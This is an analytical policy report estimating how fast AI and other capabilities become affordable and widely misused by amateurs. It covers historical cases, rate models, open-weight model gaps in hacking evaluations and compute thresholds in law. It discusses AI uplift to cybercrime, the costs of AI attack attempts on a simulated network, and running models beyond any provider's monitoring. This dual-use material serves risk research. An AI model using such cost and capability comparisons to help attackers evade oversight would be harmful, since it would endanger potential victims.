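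OpenAI filtered some dangerous biological and chemical material from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before release, it also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned version was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better at biology than open-weight models already available. That supported the decision to release gpt-oss, but it also shows that one developer's caution has a limited effect, because anyone who finds a filtered model unhelpful can download another company's.

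Filtering is also poorly suited to most of the crimes discussed here. Writing a scam email requires no rare knowledge, and much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it. A developer that removed all of that knowledge would have a much less useful programming assistant, and users would probably avoid it, as they avoided Stable Diffusion 2.0.

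## Turning the cases into an estimate, including harms that never came

The table lists the lags from the four cases. Deepfakes have three rows because video, images and voices became affordable at different times. Figures in brackets are the lags that other reasonable dates would give.

| Case | Affordability lag | Uptake lag | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing | 4 years (under 2 to 7) | 6 years (5 to 6½) | Which demonstration starts the clock |
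| Cipher cracking (DES) | 11 to 14 years (nearly 30) | Unknown | Whether an intelligence agency secretly built a machine around 1980 |
| Face-swapped video | Under 2 years | Under 2 years | Wide use judged by audience, not victims |
| Generated sexual images | 4 months | 1 to 2 years (4 to 5) | Whether DeepNude was the same capability |
| Cloned voices | 2 to 3 years | Unknown | Victims can rarely prove a voice was artificial |
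| Open-weight language models | 14 months (under 4) | Over 3 years for computer crime, and not finished | Which OpenAI model counts as the first demonstration |

The affordability lags differ so much mainly because attackers had to pay for the whole DES search themselves, whereas companies had already paid to train Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. An estimate for a new capability should therefore consider first whether anyone is likely to release the weights, and then how fast compute is getting cheaper.

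Only three of the six uptake lags are complete, and they run from about one year to six.

### What sets the uptake lag

Much of that variation comes from the wait for a packaged tool, which ranged from weeks to years. The time from tool to wide use was similar for file sharing, face-swapped videos and generated images. File sharers waited nearly five years for Napster, and wide use followed 14 months later. FakeApp came within a month or two of the first face-swapped videos, and wide use took about another 18 months. For generated images, the tool took a few months to arrive, and wide use took another nine months to two years. Firesheep fits too, since it spread within weeks after the hardware had been cheap for years.

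Three years of criminal chatbots have shown that amateurs need skill as well as a tool. Beginners could not spot mistakes in the code AI gave them, and exploiting a hash collision takes skill however cheap computing becomes. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a review by the UN's intellectual property agency, makes a similar distinction for lawful technologies: people can drive a car without understanding the engine, but adopting biotechnology takes a good deal of know-how.

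Deepfakes are the best evidence that demand affects the spread of harmful uses, because the same software, at the same price, produced millions of sexual images but very little effective political deception. Distribution mattered most for Napster, because of its index, and for Grok, because it already had an audience. Password theft suggests that easier alternatives also matter, since attackers could try passwords stolen from other sites.

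The risk of being caught is the hardest factor to judge. It didn't stop file sharing, despite the lawsuits, but it may have done more to deter imitators of the fake Biden call of January 2024. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, and the consultant who commissioned it then faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody tried the same thing on that scale before the November election. A jury acquitted the consultant in 2025, which may weaken the deterrent.

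### Harms that stayed rare or came slowly

All these cases are seriously flawed as evidence because nobody writes the history of a misuse that failed to catch on. File sharing and sexual deepfakes are well documented because they caused trouble. Market researchers have the same problem. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied only successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find.

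Counting only completed cases also distorts the trend. A capability that became affordable in 2022 can be among the completed cases in 2026 only if its uptake lag was under five years, whereas the lag for one that became affordable in 1994 could be as long as three decades. Recent lags would therefore look shorter even if uptake had not sped up. Correcting for this requires adding cases in which a capability became affordable, or seemed to, and the harm did not follow.

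After researchers forged a certificate authority's credentials in 2008, the cost of the attack fell sharply. In 2014 a blogger made a chosen-prefix MD5 collision, the difficult kind, for 65 cents of rented computing. No amateur is known to have forged a website certificate this way, probably mainly because the companies issuing certificates dropped MD5 soon after the 2008 demonstration, which left little to attack by the time the attack was cheap. Attackers also had an easier route. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates.

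**Pathogens made from published sequences.** A New York team announced in 2002 that it had made poliovirus from its published sequence, which took about three years and cost about $300,000. A Canadian team's synthesis of horsepox virus, which became public knowledge in 2017, took about six months and cost about $100,000. No amateur is known to have done anything similar. Both sums are far above an amateur's budget and both teams were trained virologists, so it is doubtful that amateurs can afford to do this yet. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated an AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a future event.

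**3D-printed guns.** In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the files for a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them over 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department ordered their removal. The group had used an $8,000 second-hand printer, but within weeks a hobbyist printed a working copy on one that cost $1,725. Harm came slowly. A man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 carried home-made weapons, some with printed parts. In December 2024 police found a partly printed pistol on the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. US police have recovered growing numbers of printed guns since about 2020, but these are still a tiny share of the guns used in crime. Ordinary guns are easier to get in the United States and work better. Printed guns have less competition from them in countries where the law makes them scarce.

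**AI text in elections.** Fear of machine-written propaganda was one reason OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 in 2019. By the 2024 elections, far better models were free to use. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. Their study, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers pictures and recordings as well as text. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* reprints the main findings, that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Reason reports that there were 39 deceptive cases, and that hiring an editor or a voice actor would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in each. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and involve no AI.

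This is decent evidence that AI removed no important barrier to political lying, but weaker evidence that little AI text was in circulation, because a database of known cases misses text that nobody recognised as artificial. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds that, to limit legal and reputational risks, influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or to use it to promote their own side.

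By the 2026 US midterms, AI had become a routine campaign tool, and many AI-generated ads did not disclose its use (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*). But the advertisers were professionals, as were the Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 invented news stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the ads failed to move voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won the Senate race in Texas. His win doesn't prove that the deepfakes lost him no votes, but the large effect people had feared did not appear.

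### A yearly rate from finished and unfinished cases

Leaving out the unfinished cases makes harm look quicker than it is. Treating them as proof that harm will never come is wrong as well, since printed guns might become common next year. The usual solution is to count the time each case has been at risk. If *d* cases have reached wide use, and all the cases together have spent *T* years at risk, the estimated yearly rate is:

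*λ* = *d* / *T*

The average wait is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance of wide use within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). Each wait is measured from when an amateur can afford the compute until wide use or, if wide use hasn't occurred, until the observations end. The figures below are rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Case | Years at risk | Wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing | 6 | Yes |
| Face-swapped video | 1.5 | Yes |
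| Generated sexual images | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3D-printed guns, from May 2013 | 13.5 | No |
| AI text in elections, from January 2022 | 5 | No |
| Open-weight models in computer crime, to July 2026 | 3.5 | No |
| Forged certificates, from 2014 | 12 | No |
| Synthetic pathogens, from 2002 | 24.5 | No |

The estimate leaves out DES and cloned voices because their harm has not been measured, which does not mean there was none. The estimate depends heavily on which of the other cases are included.

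| Cases included | Events | Years at risk | Yearly rate | Average wait | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three with wide use | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 3 years | 49% |
| Adding guns, election text and computer crime | 3 | 31 | 0.10 | 10 years | 18% |
| Adding certificates and pathogens as well | 3 | 67.5 | 0.04 | 22.5 years | 9% |

Including the harms that never came cuts the estimate by a factor of more than seven. But the last row counts too many years, because a year should count only if an amateur could have paid for the attack and there was still something to attack. Certificates fail the second condition, and pathogens probably fail the first. The middle row is therefore the most defensible, though it is still rough. Judging printed guns to have been in wide use by the end of 2024 would give four events in 29 years, a rate of 0.14 per year.

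With only three events, chance adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval around the middle rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 a year, or an average wait of three and a half to 50 years. The list of non-events is also a choice, and an analyst could lengthen it almost at will by adding cheap, harmful uses that hardly anyone attempts. It would be fairer to list every misuse that a threat report warned about in, say, 2018, and check what became of each.

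The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which the history of packaged tools contradicts. Counting only the years after a tool appeared raises the rate for the three completed cases to about 0.75 a year, because they took only about four years in total. For the six cases in the middle row, counting the gun files as a tool, the rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. A tool makes a great difference only when it was the last thing missing.

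A single rate for all misuse is a poor guide to any particular misuse. A better estimate depends on whether a new capability more closely resembles the harms that spread or the ones that never came. Copying music and making sexual images of people both had eager users, needed no skill beyond running the software, and carried little risk for any one user. Each of the harms that never came lacked at least one of these features, or there was an easier way to do the same thing.

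A single pathogen attack could be a catastrophe, so for pathogens we shouldn't wait for wide use. A record without any attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If there have been no attacks in *T* years, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly rate of up to about 3/*T*. That is 12% a year for the 24.5 years since 2002, or 32% if the means only came within reach in 2017. Nobody thinks the true rate is that high, but they think so because they know how difficult the work is, not because there have been no attacks.

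### The Bass curve

Marketing researchers have a standard model of how a product spreads, which Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many descendants. If *F* is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted the product by time *t*, then:

d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*)

The first bracket is the share of people still to adopt. The second is the rate at which they do so. Some decide independently, at rate *p*, while others copy existing users, so their rate grows with *F* and with the imitation coefficient *q*. New adoptions peak at:

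*t** = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications. At the average values, *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year, new adoptions peak after 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when about 46% of eventual users have adopted. The first 10% adopt in a little over two years.

The resemblance to file sharing's six-year uptake lag is a coincidence, because music copying took off with Napster instead of building gradually along this curve. The 6.2-year figure isn't typical of actual products either. The 32 household goods that Kohli and colleagues examined took an average of 19.6 years to go from launch to peak sales, with the electric knife taking two years and the dishwasher 49. Even that average excludes four products whose sales had not yet peaked, including the personal computer and the mobile phone.

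Products took an average of 8.3 years to go from invention to noticeable sales. Kohli and colleagues call this the incubation time, and it is much like the wait for a packaged tool. Products with long incubation times tended to spread slowly afterwards. File sharing spread quickly after its wait, perhaps because it had lacked a program rather than demand for free music.

Free software can spread much faster than a dishwasher. Nobody has to manufacture it, stock it or save up for it, and it runs on machines people already own. WIPO notes that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, because the internet was already in place. In the model, multiplying *p* and *q* by the same number divides the time to the peak by that number, so a program with values ten times those of the average consumer product peaks in about seven months. If *q* is smaller than *p*,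 adoption falls from the first day. Firesheep seemed to follow this pattern, with 129,000 downloads in little more than a day and then an average of about 18,000 a day until early December, as one would expect when people hear about a program from the news and not from each other.

This makes the curve useful for thinking about the period after a tool appears, but poor for forecasting it. Kohli and colleagues say the model fits past sales well but is unreliable until several years of data are available. By then, a harm is already widespread or has failed to spread. The model also takes the number of eventual users as given, which is the main uncertainty for a crime.

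### Whether AI spreads slowly

The best-known case for slow diffusion of AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that speed is limited at each stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They cite election manipulation as a danger that many people called imminent but that did not materialise. Although models have become much stronger, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the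 speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI's effects arrive.

Companies adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes much of the essay but accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical. An extortionist has no such obligations, so slow adoption by companies doesn't imply a long lag for misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

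Part of the argument does apply to models. Amateurs still have to wait for someone to turn a model into a packaged tool. Misuse also involves later steps that a model cannot perform, such as obtaining materials and laboratory equipment for a biological attack.

Those who expect misuse to speed up reply that AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, close the first of these gaps. An agent can write the program, install it and fix it when it fails, so the amateur no longer has to wait for someone like Shawn Fanning to write it. Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* give individuals making simple apps as an example of early adoption, and some of those individuals will want to make something harmful. There is some evidence that this has begun, since the ransomware seller Anthropic described apparently could not have written the product without Claude. But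 beginners on crime forums still gained little from AI up to mid-2026.

If the reply is right, agents remove the most variable part of the uptake lag, the years spent waiting for someone to write the tool. That leaves the nine months to two years that the completed cases took once the tool existed. This is a sensible planning figure for harms that people already want to cause and can carry out entirely in software at little risk to themselves. Agents shorten the lag much less for harms that also need a laboratory, a gun barrel or a safe way to collect a ransom.

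## Measuring how fast an AI capability becomes cheap today

When an amateur can afford an AI capability depends on whether they train a new model, rent time on a model that someone else runs, or download a published one. Training takes years to become affordable, but renting and downloading can become possible within months. An estimate based only on the cost of training will therefore usually put the date far too late.

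### Training a model anew

Suppose that training a model with the capability costs *C* today, that the amateur can spend *B*, and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*ᵗ, which equals *B* when:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

The table shows the wait before a model that costs $100 million to train today becomes affordable. A budget of $10,000 is rather high for an amateur, so the last column uses $3,000.

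| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | Wait with $10,000 | Wait with $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 9.5 years |
| 4.5-fold | 6.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 10-fold | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |

Errors in *C* affect the wait less than errors in *g*. If the model cost $500 million, the wait at *g* = 3 would be only a year and a half longer, whereas raising *g* from 3 to 10 would halve the wait.

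*g* is hard to measure. Published estimates of how fast the necessary compute falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a threefold fall in compute becomes a 4.5-fold fall in cost.

The lower estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses data up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The higher estimate is based on models released between 2023 and 2025, and tracks the least compute used so far to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks. That compute typically fell 16- to 60-fold a year, but the rate ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score, so the method is not very reliable.

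For example, in April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which moves some of the compute from training to running the model. Developers also often distil small models from large ones, in which case the saving depends on someone having trained the large model first.

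Amateurs could download a model about as capable as GPT-4 years before they could afford to train one. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023, so an amateur with $10,000 could train its equal in 2027 at *g* = 10, or in 2031 at *g* = 3. But in June 2024 Google published the weights of Gemma 2 27B, which is just small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, it scored 122.9, against 122.1 for the version of GPT-4 released a year earlier.

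### Whether efficiency gains reach small budgets

The formula assumes that costs fall equally fast for training runs of every size. Some researchers think that better algorithms mostly help large runs. If so, an amateur would wait longer than the formula predicts.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The improvements they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain in total. Others, taken from the literature, gave less than another 10-fold, so the efficiency of small training runs had risen less than 100-fold.

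They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as compute grows. The larger was the move from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

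A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold. With cheaper chips included, the cost of a $100 million model would fall to $10,000 in 7 years at the first rate and in just over 11 at the second. A capability that now needs an enormous training run would probably take somewhere between the two. The gains are large for runs of that size but would shrink as the necessary run got smaller, so the cost would fall quickly at first and more slowly as it approached an amateur's budget.

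Experiments at the University of Chicago support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with and without various improvements. Three improvements that help models of any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Those expected to help only large models gave the small ones no benefit or made them worse. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99% of the total gain so far has come from advances that need a lot of compute.

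By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, tested whether improvements had changed how steeply performance rises with scale and found at most a negligible effect. But it used historical models, and the later ones were usually larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not settle the question because there are too few frontier models of very different sizes.

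Most of the evidence for the bias toward large runs is extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while some open-weight models have a trillion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating the bias as conclusively shown. The paper also gives a good reason not to rely on the bias, which is that people short of compute would look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

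The evidence favours some bias toward scale, which makes amateurs less likely to train dangerous models themselves but gives much less protection against their downloading one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 per chip-hour, even the smaller figure comes to over $5 million. Amateurs could not afford that, but they can download the trained model for free.

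### Renting a model

Someone who rents a model pays only to run it, and many tasks are already within an amateur's budget. AISI measured this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt, using up to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $3,000, an amateur could buy about 35 attempts with Opus, 65 with GLM-5.2 or 2,500 with DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek got less far into the network, and its extra attempts would not help if they all failed at the same step.

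On shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For work of this kind, safeguards rather than price are the obstacle to renting a closed model. Open-weight models can also be rented, so users don't need to buy hardware. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written.

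Falling prices matter more for attacks that take thousands of attempts. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, based on the cost of running whole benchmarks. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged. The price per token alone would exaggerate the decline, because newer models use many more tokens. They counted only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Counting every model makes the decline almost half as large.

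Part of the fall in price came from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which any provider can offer and so should sell for close to what they cost to run. After they also allowed for cheaper chips, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

The rates behind the average also vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The data for a programming benchmark covered only 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility of no improvement.

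The same formula works for running costs. An attack that costs $100,000 to run today would cost $3,000 in 2.2 years if prices fell fivefold a year, and in 1.5 years if they fell tenfold. It would take one year at the fastest rate of decline in the GPQA results and more than six and a half years at the slowest.

### Downloading a model

An amateur who relies on downloaded models gets a capability only once an open-weight model matches the closed model that first had it. Most measurements of this open-closed gap come from Epoch AI, AISI, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which collects its work on the subject, has the most recent figure for hacking.

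| Measurement | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | About May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | About May 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
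| AISI, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

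The phrase "not clearly better" makes this a lenient test. Epoch AI repeated the scoring many times on resampled data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the repeats. If the open model had to score higher, the average gap would be six months. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, and the gap grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

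The two ends of AISI's range of four to seven months come from different kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to problems for specialists with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was the simulated attacks. In one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them and they include no active defenders.

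CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and also found it four months behind in hacking. On a combined measure that included science, mathematics and software engineering, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

For the public and private benchmarks, the gap is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model reaching it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier. Across about 110 such crossings, the gap was smallest around that time and has grown since.

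### Why the measurements differ

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and makers of open-weight models seem to do so more than makers of closed ones. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider because the private test is harder, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which it had matched in hacking.

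Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside providers, and some providers introduce faults that lower the models' scores. Eight to ten months is still the safer assumption for a capability that developers have no particular reason to train for.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI compared release dates, so they measured the gap at its smallest, on the day a new open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI's average for general ability includes the weeks between releases, when the gap grows. If a leading open-weight model appears every two months, the average gap is about one month longer than the gap on release day.

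Results also vary from task to task:

- On 291 hacking tasks, the company Lyptus Research found a gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.
- On defensive security work, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found the best open and closed models almost level.
- *Archi* (2026), which tested AI assistants for running a particle-physics experiment, found that the best open-weight model matched a closed one about four months older.
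- On questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months.

An open model can lead on a single benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind.

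These figures all show how long open-weight models took to reach a level they have now reached, which is not necessarily how long they will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on one popular index, but that the best closed model at the time was well ahead of both. This difference matters most after a sudden advance. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% and GLM-5.2 21%. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

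There is no clear trend. AISI's gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's gap in general ability widened from three months to four. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable planning range after an ordinary advance, but the gap may be longer after a large advance.

### From a data centre to a gaming card

The best open-weight models are too large for most home computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which an amateur would have to rent. To run a model that no provider can monitor or switch off, a person needs one that fits on hardware they own.

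In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card, then priced at under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking by user preference. Epoch AI thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

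The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has about 29.8 GiB. Epoch AI set aside 2 GiB for the software and 6.6 GiB for the data the model stores about the conversation, assuming up to about 8,000 tokens. The remaining 21 GiB or so can hold about 40 billion parameters compressed to just over half a byte each.

That assumption about length suits a short chat better than a long hacking task. Some reasoning models produce 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 GiB and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Users can fit a larger model by compressing it further, which makes its answers worse, or by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it much slower. The estimated lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore more reliable for writing text than for long attacks that a model carries out alone.

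### What could widen the gap

The published gap is misleading when companies delay or withhold models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in November. The measured gap is four months, but amateurs got the capability ten months after it first existed. Epoch AI notes that its figures may understate the true gap because leading companies do not always release their best models. Axios reported in August 2026 that some US companies were slowing releases because of security risks, and even Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

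Holding a model back also stops competitors from distilling it. A company that releases a closed model can try to block accounts that collect answers in bulk. People disagree about how much this slows competitors. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that people who credit Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and has its work marked automatically. Leading US companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them, often in China, later buy the same ones for much less. If Lambert is right, stopping distillation would delay competitors but not prevent them from catching up.

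Lambert expects open-weight models to have more trouble keeping up as closed models move into law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are less public than computer code. By the same reasoning, limits on distillation will probably delay hacking less than they delay misuse that depends on private data or specialist experience.

Memory has also become scarcer and more expensive in 2026 as data centres buy more of it. This makes open-weight models more expensive to run at home, though it does not delay their release. Doubling the price of suitable hardware would cancel about 1.7 years of improvement at 49% a year. A single gaming card might still cost no more than a few thousand dollars, but the larger machines that run models such as GLM-5.3-flash already cost $5,000 to $15,000 and would become even harder for amateurs to afford. Renting would reduce the effect because many users share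 the cost of each machine.

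## Calculating how long a training-compute threshold holds

A compute threshold delays misuse by amateurs only if the duties it imposes lead companies that train large models to withhold dangerous ones or guard them better. The delay ends when another developer trains an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold and publishes the weights.

### What the laws and bills require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it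 as posing one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer above that threshold must publish a report on each new model, and one with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that amendments had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois also has a frontier law. None of the three state laws bans the release of weights, and according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

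Congress has passed nothing comparable, but members have put forward three proposals. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
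|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous it was.

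Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The comparison gives no compute figure for the models either proposal would cover, and the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives none for SAFE AI. The July text of FRONTIER is therefore the clearest guide to where Congress might set a compute threshold.

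### The formula

The formula for when an amateur can afford to train a model works here too, with operations in place of dollars. If training a model with some capability takes *C* FLOP today, the law applies above *F* FLOP, and better methods divide the compute needed by *a* each year, the capability reaches the line after *t* years:

*t* = ln(*C*/*F*) / ln(*a*)

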